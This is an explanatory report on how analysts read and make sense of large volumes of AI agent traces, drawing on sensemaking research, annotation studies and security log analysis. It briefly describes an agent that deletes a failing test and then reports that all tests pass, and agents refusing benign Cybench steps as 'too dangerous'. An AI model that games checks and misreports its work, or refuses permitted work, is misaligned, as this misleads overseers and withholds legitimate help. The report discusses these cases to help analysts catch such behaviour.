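# How well can people make sense of large volumes of AI agent traces?

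## What is an agent trace, and what does making sense of one involve?

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A large language model, which produces text in response to text, chooses the steps. The model cannot open a file or load a web page on its own, so developers surround it with software, usually called a harness or scaffold, that passes it instructions, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing agents, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Chatbots may use tools too, but *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that work out for themselves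 how to get a task done, whereas a chatbot uses tools mainly to meet a user's specific request.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trace is the step-by-step record of a run. The terminology is not yet standard. Anthropic treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, while Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, use "log" for any record produced by using an AI system. This report uses "trace" for all of these, and "analyst" for anyone who reads traces, including developers, evaluators, safety investigators and ordinary users. Agents now produce far more traces than a team can read.

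### The parts of a trace

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for recording calls to language models, include a small example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a weather function and gives Paris as the location. The surrounding software adds the function's result (rainy, 57°F) to the record under the same identifier as the call, and the model then writes its answer. A working agent repeats this cycle of call and result many times, and a full trace has six kinds of content.

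| Part | Who writes it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Developer and user | The task, standing rules, sometimes a list of available tools |
| Recorded reasoning | The agent's model | Working notes on what to do next, where the model and set-up make them available |
| Tool calls | The agent's model | Each action the agent asks for, with its details |
| Tool results | The tool, by way of the surrounding software | File contents, command output, web pages, error messages |
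| Timestamps and other metadata | The surrounding software | Times, model name, amount of text processed, error codes |
| Self-report | The agent's model | A closing message about what the agent did |

The middle column shows that half of these parts come from the agent itself. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked the flight. Checking that claim means looking for a reservation in the airline's database, which may not be part of the trace. Tool results are closer to independent evidence, but an analyst can easily skim past them. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", a strong hint to the model that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later.

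The parts of a trace that software records also have gaps. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the amount of text that goes into and out of each model call, and requires an error type whenever a call fails. A team has to switch on recording of the messages themselves and the agent's standing instructions, and OpenTelemetry warns that this text may contain private information. A team that keeps the defaults can therefore know how often its agent called the model and which calls failed, but not what the messages contained. The recorded name of the company supplying the model is also only a best guess, because some services pass requests on to models that other companies run.

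### Three jobs for an analyst

An analyst may read traces to check whether one result is right, to find out why a run failed, or to learn how agents usually work across many runs. Much of the disagreement about how far a trace can safely be shortened arises because people have different purposes in mind.

Some results can be checked without a trace, by querying the airline's database or running the code the agent wrote. The trace becomes necessary when a result depends on choices that can't be seen in the result itself. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent to investigate why writing out their reasoning first helps models on some reasoning tests but not others. By morning the agent has gone through more than 120 papers, come up with 12 hypotheses, and run 46 experiments that left 166 reports to read. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and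 adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partly correct answers. Even if every number in the reports is accurate, the conclusion could mislead a reader who doesn't know about the threshold. The researcher needs to know the few consequential decisions and the reasons for them, and to be able to trace each finding back to the decisions behind it.

Suh and colleagues think asking the agent what it did only partly helps the researcher. Follow-up questions work for people who know what they want to retrieve, and the researcher has no reason yet to ask about a threshold.

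Finding the cause of a failure requires following the order of events and reading closely. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for the "critical juncture" at which the agent departed from a known solution, and note that the five or so turns on either side of a moment of interest can be more useful than the whole trace. The cause may also have little to do with the agent. A "command not found" error can mean that whoever set up the task forgot to install a program. Anthropic describes a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the automatic test looks in one particular place, a capable agent can fail. An analyst who read only the agent's messages would probably blame the agent, so the analyst also needs to see the instructions, the tool results and the test.

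Learning how agents usually work requires many traces, because agents vary between runs. Anthropic notes that an agent may fail a task tomorrow that it passed today. The traces must share a format, include successes as well as failures, and have enough metadata to compare like with like. Some questions can be answered by counting, such as whether agents that write longer reasoning succeed more often, an example from Dubois and colleagues. Others require reading first. For example, an analyst can't count how agents recover from a failed command without having read enough traces to know what a recovery looks like. Dubois and colleagues therefore want analysts to read some traces by hand before automating anything, a step they think people are often tempted to skip. They also stress that this reading cannot establish a trend without systematic statistical analysis.

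### Sensemaking

Researchers call this kind of work sensemaking, which means organising information so that it answers one's question, and revising that organisation when facts do not fit. The idea is much older than AI agents and draws on three bodies of work.

Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, defined it as a search for a representation, by which they meant a scheme such as a table or a set of categories, together with the work of putting data into that scheme to answer a particular question. Data that do not fit they called residue, and residue is what pushes people to change the scheme. They also treated the whole business as a matter of cost:

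total cost = finding a scheme + finding the data + entering the data + doing the task itself

Their main case was a team at Xerox that in 1989 set out to build one general training course from the documentation of 21 laser printers. The team wrote four versions of its template for describing a printer. The third still allowed two people to describe the same machine in quite different ways, which would have complicated automatic comparison. Extracting and entering the data took more than 75% of the project's time. With the data entered, software could group similar parts and functions, and the designers could compare two to three times as many properties as before.

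The same pattern appears when people read traces. Dubois and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and its scores were unexpectedly low. Their scheme then had two categories, pass and fail. When they read some of the low-scoring traces, they found the agent declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway, so they added a category for refusals and searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They then read more traces and found plain refusals that contained none of the words they had searched for, so they had to change the scheme again. Both changes came from reading traces, so software that sorts traces into fixed categories would cut the main cost of the Xerox project but also give the analyst fewer chances to come across residue.

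Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who also co-wrote the 1993 paper, went on to study intelligence analysts. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, divides the analysts' work into two loops. In the foraging loop, they search for information, filter and read it, and extract what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, they build and revise a mental model that best fits the evidence. They move back and forth between the loops, working from data to theory or from theory to data. For somebody reading traces, foraging means picking runs to open and copying out the steps that look important. Sensemaking begins with a conjecture, such as that the agent gives up whenever a test takes too long. The reader then looks for runs in which a test took too long but the agent did not give up.

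The two loops can go wrong separately, and Pirolli set a separate aim for each. The first is to increase the amount of useful data an analyst gets through in a given time. The second is to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A better search tool for traces helps with the first aim but may not help with the second.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his collaborators observe that people always bring some starting viewpoint to data, however thin. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) calls this viewpoint a frame, which may take the form of a story, a map or a script. Frames define what counts as data, and data in turn force changes in the frame. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a three-year study for the US Army, defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. When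 something does not fit, people may question the frame, look for another, or preserve the one they have by explaining the awkward fact away.

In one of their experiments, experience made people more likely to ask a useful question but no better at working out the answer from the text alone. Participants read about a bus service for Serb students in Kosovo, where US forces had withdrawn the armoured escort in stages and the number of riders had fallen from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped riding, or said they would want to find out, compared with only 4% of the trained novices. The real reason was that the students' mothers would not let them go, which only three participants in total thought of.

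Reading an agent's self-report before the trace can influence how an analyst interprets the steps. Suppose the agent reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. A failed test halfway through the trace then looks like a problem the agent solved, but an analyst who checks why the test stopped failing might find that the agent deleted it.

Sieck and colleagues argued that tools that condense large amounts of raw data can reveal patterns nobody had seen, but cannot transmit understanding to an analyst, who still has to interpret and question the output. Their conclusion applies directly to traces, though they derived it from their model without testing it, and they had in mind tools such as charts of who communicates with whom. The argument is harder to apply to a language model's summary, because the summary is a story, which is one of the forms a frame can take, and a busy reader may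 accept it without question.

### Normal work

Accident investigators start from something that went wrong, but some safety researchers also study how things go right, an approach that Erik Hollnagel, one of its main proponents, named Safety-II. They study normal work, meaning work that ends acceptably, including the adjustments, workarounds and recoveries that made it do so. They argue that the same everyday adjustments lie behind both good and bad outcomes. An agent that finds a program missing, substitutes another and finishes the task has done normal work, and its trace may contain the same error message that an analyst would focus on in a failed run. Dubois and colleagues advise reading passes as well as failures, including runs that barely passed and successes that took so few steps that the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Their aim, though, is more to catch faulty tests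 than to learn how good work gets done. Scores also don't always show which runs ended acceptably. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a simulated flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better solution than the one the test was designed to accept.

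## How much do agents record, and how much can a person read?

An analyst who studies successful runs as well as failed ones has more to read, and a single research project can already produce more than its members could reasonably read. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The team made 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and published traces containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, an average of about 115,000 tokens per run. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of a word.

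### How much agents record

Ordinary software development also leaves a large record. SWE-chat is a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who chose to have them recorded. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed a release with 5,851 sessions, about 2.7 million turns and 355,942 tool calls. By September 2026, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, 2 million tool calls and 11.6 million logged events, according to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The average number of tool calls per session rose from about 61 to about 111, but the later release covers more than three times as many projects, so the two averages may not describe the same kind of work.

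These counts overstate how much there is for a person to read, because a "turn" in the earlier release is any entry in the file. Tool calls, agents' messages and recorded reasoning make up only about 15% of the turns, and the rest includes progress updates and tool results. Agents still take many more actions than people explicitly ask for. Developers in the larger release wrote about 229,000 prompts, or one for every nine tool calls.

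AI companies have much more to review. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over tens of millions of its own staff's coding traces in five months and sent about 1,000 conversations, at most about one in 10,000, to people for review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents did less work in total than the humans. If the researchers had done nothing in August but watch their agents in real time, they could have followed about a third of what the agents did.

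A small team can produce similarly extreme volumes. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer and the creator of the open-source project OpenClaw, ran about 100 coding agents for a month at a cost of $1.3 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that his team of three used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests. Each of the three would have had to look at nearly three requests a second, eight hours a day for 30 days, for the team to glance at every request once.

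In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole. This is an estimate of what chips could do, not of how many traces anyone has stored. But if agents used all the new capacity, the number of people reading traces would have to grow about as fast to keep covering the same share of them.

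### How long the reading would take

Suppose that a token averages 0.75 of an English word and that an adult reads 238 words a minute. Both numbers are rough assumptions, and they suit ordinary prose better than code or error messages. Reading all the model calls from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would then take:

2.5 billion tokens × 0.75 = 1.875 billion words

1.875 billion words ÷ 238 words a minute ÷ 60 ≈ 131,000 hours

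Reading the text would take one person about 66 years at 2,000 hours a year. Producing it cost about 30 cents per hour of reading time.

The calculation greatly overstates how much there is to read, because model calls repeat earlier text. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness usually sends the whole conversation again each time. In a run of *n* calls, the model processes the first stretch of text *n* times, the second *n* − 1 times, and so on. If every call adds the same amount of new text, then:

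text processed ÷ distinct text = (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

The ratio is 10.5 for a run of 20 calls and about 50 for a run of 100 calls. If the leaderboard's runs averaged 20 calls, a number used here only for illustration, the distinct text would take about 12,500 hours to read, or a little over six working years. The true amount is probably even smaller, because several models attempted the same tasks and their traces share the same instructions.

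The number of tokens a language model uses to review a set of traces can vary fivefold without any change in how much there is for a person to read. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for mistakes in a set of traces. Giving it each trace whole took 17,106 tokens. Going through the traces one step at a time took 87,720, even though that search stopped as soon as the model reported a mistake.

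Averages are also a poor guide to any particular trace. *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* measured token use on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source software. The most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. Among repeated attempts at a single task, the most expensive run cost roughly twice as much as the cheapest.

### How long people actually take

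People who build datasets of agent failures have recorded how long they spent on each trace. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through 148 traces step by step, marking each error, its type, the evidence for it and how much it mattered. This took an average of 30 minutes per trace for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web research, and 40 minutes for SWE-bench. Four rounds of checking by machine learning researchers brought the total time per trace to about 110 minutes for GAIA and 120 for SWE-bench.

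The annotators cannot have read everything in the files. The average GAIA file contains about 287,000 tokens, which would take 15 hours to read at the speed assumed above, and the average SWE-bench file would take more than 32. A few very large files raise these averages, but even the shortest GAIA file would take over an hour and the shortest SWE-bench file over six. A person can safely skip much of this text, which is formatting, identifiers and repeated conversation, but perhaps not all of it. SWE-bench traces had about four times as many steps as GAIA traces, yet annotators spent only a third longer on them, or a little over a minute per step compared with three and a half for GAIA. The SWE-bench steps may have been simpler, or the annotators may have skimmed them, and we can't tell which from the published times.

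Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators a narrower job on a dataset called Who&When. Three experts in AI agents examined 184 failed traces from multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together, and named the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined average of about 27 minutes per trace. Most of the systems produced no more than 10 steps, although the longest trace had 130. The team annotated only 30 randomly chosen GAIA tasks from its most elaborate system, and left out the rest because the long traces were too complex to annotate. The average therefore covers only traces that the researchers were willing to take on, and is a poor guide to the time needed for a run of several thousand steps.

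These measured times allow a better estimate for the leaderboard, which includes tasks from both GAIA and SWE-bench.

| Way of estimating the work for 21,730 runs | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Read all text in the model calls | 131,000 | 66 |
| Read each stretch of text once, assuming 20 calls a run | 12,500 | 6 |
| Annotate once at the GAIA pace of Deshpande and colleagues (30 minutes) | 10,900 | 5 |
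| Annotate and check four times at the same pace (110 minutes) | 39,800 | 20 |

A large company that cared enough about the answer could put five working years into reading the runs, though producing them took far less effort. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 a trace. At that rate, reading all of the leaderboard's runs once would cost about $275,000, nearly seven times the cost of running the agents.

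Researchers with large collections of traces read a small part of them. For SWE-chat, two people rated the success of 100 sessions by hand, and Baumann and colleagues then inspected the 50 sessions that a language model had rated lowest. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its catalogue of problems with agent tests on a close reading of hundreds of traces. That is a lot for a team of 11 to read, but a small fraction of the traces publicly available.

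### How far readers agree

Time spent on a trace is only useful if the reader reaches a sound judgement, and one rough check is whether other readers reach the same one. Researchers often measure this with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much annotators agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Results for agent traces vary widely. In one study cataloguing how multi-agent systems fail, six annotators worked through 200 traces averaging more than 15,000 lines each. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, four expert annotators reached only 0.398 on the label for grounding, where lapses included stating a count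 without confirming it. If annotators would agree half the time by chance, the two kappas correspond to agreement in 94% and 70% of cases.

The higher figure shows that people can apply a set of failure categories consistently, at least on a small sample. It doesn't show that they would agree on what caused a failure, which is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To find it, an annotator has to imagine how the run would have gone without a given mistake, and several agents may have made mistakes. The three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how often two people working alone would have chosen the same step.

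Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement on TRAIL as high because reviewers changed only 5.63% of the SWE-bench steps they checked and 5.31% of the GAIA steps. This is weaker evidence than a high kappa because the reviewers were checking someone else's labels, which is easier to agree with than labeling independently. Annotators also found no error in about 71% of the steps in the dataset, and it is easier to agree about a step in which nothing went wrong. Reviewers most often revised labels for wasteful use of resources and for statements the agent had made up. Deciding whether a repeated search was wasteful requires judging what a reasonable agent would have done instead.

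### What holds readers back

Reading time is the obvious limit for anyone who wants to read every trace. Even if OpenAI's "tens of millions" of traces meant only 10 million, spending half an hour on each would take 5 million hours, or about 6,000 people working full-time for the five months in question. People couldn't increase their reading speed enough to make much difference.

For a single trace, the evidence suggests that missing context is a bigger obstacle than reading speed. To find out whether a web page contained a fact that an agent failed to find, Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to go through the agent's browsing history and visit each site themselves. The annotators for TRAIL did not check anything outside the trace, and Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would have taken longer. Their times of 30 and 40 minutes therefore don't include checking whether what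 the agent found was true.

Some of the missing context comes from inside the system. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions may be spread across the benchmark, the harness and the company that supplies the model, so it can be difficult to work out exactly what the agent received. When a run has several agents or parallel branches, readers also have to work out what information each agent had at the time.

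Expertise matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate because the annotators for TRAIL and Who&When were specialists, and neither project gave the same traces to beginners. The doubts expressed by Zhang and colleagues' experts suggest that knowing about agents is not enough, and knowing the task may help more. A developer reviewing an agent's work on their own software already knows what they asked for and how the code should behave, while an outside evaluator may have to learn both from the trace. But developers don't necessarily read more closely as a result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

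Teams can supply some of the missing context when they record a run. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping the material given to the grader, the marking criteria and the grader's decision alongside the agent's final answer. This makes the record longer, but an analyst who can see why a run failed its test may need less time to understand it.

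## What did earlier research on data overload and log analysis find?

Pilots, nuclear plant operators and intelligence analysts had more data than they could interpret long before AI agent traces existed. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) tried to explain why better computers kept failing to solve this problem. The paper builds on their 1998 report of the same name for the US Air Force, which draws on studies of space shuttle mission control, aircraft cockpits, nuclear control rooms and operating theatres.

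According to the 1998 report, most accident investigations find, in some form, that the necessary data were available but nobody could work out what they meant together. After lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, one controller recalled that all the alarm lights came on, so they were no help in working out what had gone wrong. Technology has greatly increased the amount of data available to people, but their ability to interpret it has grown slowly, if at all. Woods and colleagues call this the data availability paradox.

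### Why showing less data is not enough

Woods and colleagues describe three explanations for data overload, each with a different remedy. If the problem is clutter, designers should show fewer items on the screen. If it is a workload bottleneck, with more to analyse than time allows, software should do some of the analysis or help with it. Woods and colleagues put most weight on the third explanation, that people struggle to find what is significant because nobody knows in advance which data will be informative. The remedy is to organise the data around a model of the work, so that a knowledgeable person can see what stands out.

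Significance is hard to find because it depends on context. An alarm light means one thing when the rest of the panel is dark and another when every light is on. Significance also depends on what the observer knows, expects and wants to find out. The report's example is a computer printout from a radio observatory in Ohio that was searching for signals from other civilisations. Every 12 seconds, the computer added a character to each of 50 columns, one per radio channel, to show how far the signal stood above the background. It used digits up to nine and letters for higher values. In 1977, the astronomer Jerry Ehman noticed the sequence 6EQUJ5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" in the margin.

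To most people the sequence would look like any other part of the page, but Ehman knew what the characters stood for and that years of printouts had shown only weak, random signals. The sequence also rose and fell just as it would if a fixed source in the sky had passed through the telescope's beam. Software that reported only the strongest reading of the day would have kept the U and discarded the rise and fall that made it interesting.

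The printout was itself heavily condensed, with one character per channel for every 12 seconds of radio signal. It worked because its designer kept the readings side by side and in order, so that an expert could compare them. The objections to filtering and summarising therefore don't apply to all condensing. A filter requires somebody to define what is important before looking at the data, and a summary gives the reader somebody else's choice of what is important. The 2002 paper states the constraint as "organisation precedes selectivity". On this view, designers should first display the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in a particular field, because people can't choose well what to look at until they see them.

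This argument rests on case studies, and the software of the 1990s could adapt little to what a particular reader wanted to know. A language model can follow an instruction to find, for example, every point where an agent changed its plan, but a person still has to think of what to look for.

### How experts narrowed 2,000 documents

In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (2001), Patterson, Roth and Woods also observed ten professional intelligence analysts as they tried to explain the loss of the Ariane 501 rocket. The analysts had between 7 and 30 years of experience, but none specialised in the subject. The rocket had exploded soon after lift-off on its maiden flight in June 1996, because software reused from the slower Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's horizontal velocity. The analysts had to give a short spoken briefing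 on when the accident happened, why, and what its immediate effects were.

The analysts worked with about 2,000 press and trade articles. Roughly 60% dealt directly with the accident, 35% gave useful background, and about 5% were irrelevant, including some about women named Ariane. The researchers had marked nine articles as especially informative. The software had keyword search, lists of titles and dates, and a text editor for notes. It displayed one article at a time. The analysts thought aloud while two researchers watched.

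The results cover eight people. One person left out of the results studied the wrong satellite failure, and another would not do the task without a printer because he normally compared printed documents side by side and marked the discrepancies.

All eight analysts narrowed the material in much the same way. One analyst's first search returned 725 articles. Once he knew the date of the accident, he excluded everything published before June 1996, which left 419. He did no more keyword searches, opened 28 articles and relied mainly on three. The eight analysts' final searches returned 22 to 419 articles. They opened 4 to 29 of these, at most 1.5% of the collection, and based their briefings on one to four.

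No analyst opened more than six of the nine best articles, and none knew what they had missed. One analyst's final search returned eight of the nine among 194 results, but the analyst then opened 12 articles, none of them among those eight. Better search results alone would not have prevented such misses. Titles and dates were poor guides to quality. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little in it, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software", published four days later, was one of the nine.

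Patterson and colleagues compared the four analysts who relied on at least one of the best articles with the four who relied on none.

| | Relied on at least one of the best articles | Relied on none |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 10.5 years | 11 years |
| Average time on the analysis | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Average number of articles read | 22 | 7 |
| Inaccurate statements in the four briefings | 0 | 6 |

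The researchers looked into nine other explanations for the difference, such as knowledge of the subject and skill at searching, and concluded that the more accurate analysts had simply been more persistent. The study had four people in each group and didn't control how long anyone worked, so it can't show that more time would have made the others more accurate. Accurate briefings could also be incomplete. One analyst made no errors but left out 11 of the 20 points on which the researchers scored each briefing.

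The deadline doesn't fully explain why people stopped. Sessions lasted three to four hours, yet nobody spent more than 96 minutes on the analysis. One analyst stopped after seven articles because he judged from the remaining titles that he would find nothing new. The last article he read contradicted his account of why the rocket had swivelled, but he gave no sign of noticing.

Some errors came from reasonable assumptions. An analyst said that insurance would cover the loss of the satellites on board, as it often does, but it did not cover these. Other errors came from articles that were wrong. A second analyst read the same mistaken explanation of the swivel, noticed that another article disagreed, and chose correctly because the other article was more recent and came from a better source. He overlooked a third article, open earlier in the session, that would have settled the question.

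Outdated information was the hardest to catch. Early reports predicted that the loss would end the satellites' scientific programme. Within a month there was talk of rebuilding one of the four, and seven months after the accident the press reported that all four would be rebuilt. The analyst who stopped after seven articles had read none of these updates and said in his briefing that the programme was over. Patterson and colleagues point out that checking a fact against two independent sources would catch most errors of the other kinds but not outdated information, since two early reports can agree and both be out of date.

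### What people do with machine logs

The analysts in the Ariane study read articles that people wrote for other people. Machine logs are closer to the tool calls and results in an agent trace, because software writes them as events occur. They also accumulate faster. For *Visual Firewall Log Analysis* (2022), Schufrin, Lücke-Tieke and Kohlhammer worked with an IT company on its firewall logs. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, and a ten-minute sample of the company's logs contained about 1.5 million lines.

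People who use such logs begin by discarding most of them. *Analyzing Log Analysis* (Alspaugh, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 203,691 queries from Splunk, a commercial tool for searching logs. A typical query might keep only the lines containing "error", count them by error code and look up each code's meaning. The researchers sorted Splunk's 134 commands into 17 types of operation and found that 99% of queries filtered the data. About 42% also combined many lines into a single figure, such as a count or an average. Splunk could group similar events and search for anomalies automatically, but people rarely used those features.

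The 99% figure partly reflects the design of Splunk, in which almost every query begins with a search command. The analysis used 17,085 distinct queries that people had saved to run on a schedule. The researchers excluded queries labelled as typed by hand, because scripts had generated some of them and there was no easy way to tell which. People schedule a query when they already know what they want to keep checking, so these queries reveal much less about how people work out what to ask, which is the harder part of sensemaking.

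Alspaugh and colleagues tried to understand people's work from a step-by-step record of their actions, and had the same difficulties as readers of agent traces. They could see each command but not the data it ran on or the problem the user was trying to solve. They found it hard to infer a larger activity from a sequence of small steps, and could not rule out that users were doing more sophisticated analysis than the commands suggested. To fill some of the gap, they surveyed Splunk's sales engineers about 39 customer organisations. The engineers said these customers mostly did simple arithmetic, extracted pieces of text and worked with dates.

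Engineers who run large online services also use distributed traces, which follow a single request through the many programs that handle it. Google's engineers used a tracing system called Dapper to find delays and bugs, check that data were correct and work out what resources were needed to access them. Alspaugh and colleagues infer from published descriptions that these engineers used much the same operations as Splunk's users. Some of the software for recording agents comes from this tradition, and OpenTelemetry records a model call as a "span", the usual word for one step of a distributed trace.

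Analysts can filter logs down to the relevant lines quickly, but understanding those lines can take much longer. Bridges, Vincent and colleagues (2018) interviewed analysts from six security centres in *Forming IDEAS Interactive Data Exploration & Analysis System*. At one large organisation, several computers had been infected with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Analysts retrieved the infected machines' logs with one quick query. They then needed about 80 hours to work out what the ransomware had done before it locked the files, because they had to compare those logs by hand with logs from healthy machines.

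The comparison was necessary because the ransomware's actions were not obviously suspicious on their own. One of the most telling clues was a file called "dllhost.exe", which means little without knowing how often that name appears on a healthy machine. Bridges and colleagues built software that takes two sets of logs and ranks the features that best distinguish them. To detect ransomware this way, it needs logs from uninfected machines. On logs from a few infected and uninfected computers, many of the top features matched known actions of the ransomware. They hoped that such a tool could cut the work to a few hours, though they had not yet tried it in a working security centre.

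### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have long used software to select which events people should review. Even that selection can be too large for them to get through. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day.

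Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them in the UK. The title comes from one interviewee, who estimated that 99% of the alarms at their centre were false and said that the team still had to look at them. One survey respondent estimated that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

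When the researchers asked what people meant by a false alarm, they found that in most cases the software had correctly detected what it was set up to detect, but the activity was legitimate. Interviewees called these cases benign triggers. For example, security software flags the words "drop table" because some attackers use that command to try to destroy databases. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, so every sale set off the alarm. The centre could not turn the alarm off, because a real attack would contain the same words.

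Analysts needed local knowledge to recognise when unusual activity had a harmless cause. A network that went quiet on a Friday looked broken until somebody remembered that the customer's working week in Dubai might be different. A large flow of data to another company made sense once the analysts learned that their customer had just bought that company. At one centre, a surge of unusual traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. The networking team, who sat next to them, did not know the cause either.

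Interviewees most trusted alarms that combined several sources and that they had designed themselves for the organisation they were protecting. They least trusted commercial products that gave a one-sentence description and kept the reasoning secret, because analysts then had to go back to the raw data to find out what had happened. Too many unhelpful alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, where newly installed software detected the intruders' malware. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

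Even analysts who judge an alarm correctly may not be able to say why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly told real problems from false alarms in 83% of cases, but hardly ever gave a correct justification. The 83% would be less impressive if most of the alarms were false, because someone who called every alarm false would also do well. The lack of good explanations matters more for people who read agent traces, because a correct verdict may be enough to close a security alarm, but an analyst who wants to improve an agent needs to know what went wrong.

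### How far the findings apply to agent traces

The Ariane study's findings about narrowing probably also apply to anyone who picks runs from a long list. The list might show a score, a length and the first line of the self-report, which are about as informative as the titles and dates of news articles. An analyst who opens a dozen runs on that basis can miss the best evidence without knowing it. Patterson and colleagues wanted tools to draw people's attention to informative material they had not thought to look for, help them keep track of conflicts and updates, and discourage them from stopping too soon. They expected software to be unreliable at identifying the best documents, so they wanted people to be able to inspect its suggestions easily and redirect it. The same advice seems sensible for a tool that recommends which traces to open.

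Agent traces also have a close equivalent of benign triggers. An automatic scanner that counts failed commands will flag both runs that the failures ruined and runs in which the agent worked around them, and a person has to read the surrounding steps to tell them apart. Security analysts are better placed to do this because they may watch one network for years and learn what is normal on it. A team testing a new model has no such experience, and an agent may do the same task differently each time. Engineers who read distributed traces also have an advantage, since they can check a request's path against the code that determined it, whereas an agent chooses its own path.

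Log analysis depends mainly on keyword filters, which are less reliable on agent traces. A program usually writes the same message whenever the same thing happens, so a search for that message will find every case. Agents can phrase the same thing in many ways, which is why Dubois and colleagues' keyword search missed some refusals.

Unlike firewalls, agents also explain themselves in prose. This makes a trace easier to follow than a log but raises a problem that Patterson and colleagues observed in the Ariane study. The analysts were comparing articles whose writers had already fitted the evidence to an explanation, and they chose between them largely by judging the source. They preferred, for instance, a later article from a respected publication to an early one in translation. The researchers had expected them to weigh pieces of evidence and work out which explanation fitted best.

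That skill is of limited use on a trace, because the agent under investigation also wrote the explanation. Some of the Ariane analysts counted two descriptions from the same source as confirmation of each other, and a reader who is reassured when an agent's reasoning matches its self-report makes the same mistake. But a reader of traces can also check the tool results, whereas the Ariane analysts had only other people's accounts of the evidence. The trace is also in order, so a reader who suspects that an early statement is out of date can look further down. However, the analysts had about 2,000 articles on one accident, while each trace usually describes a different run, so reading other traces won't reveal whether an agent told the truth in this one.

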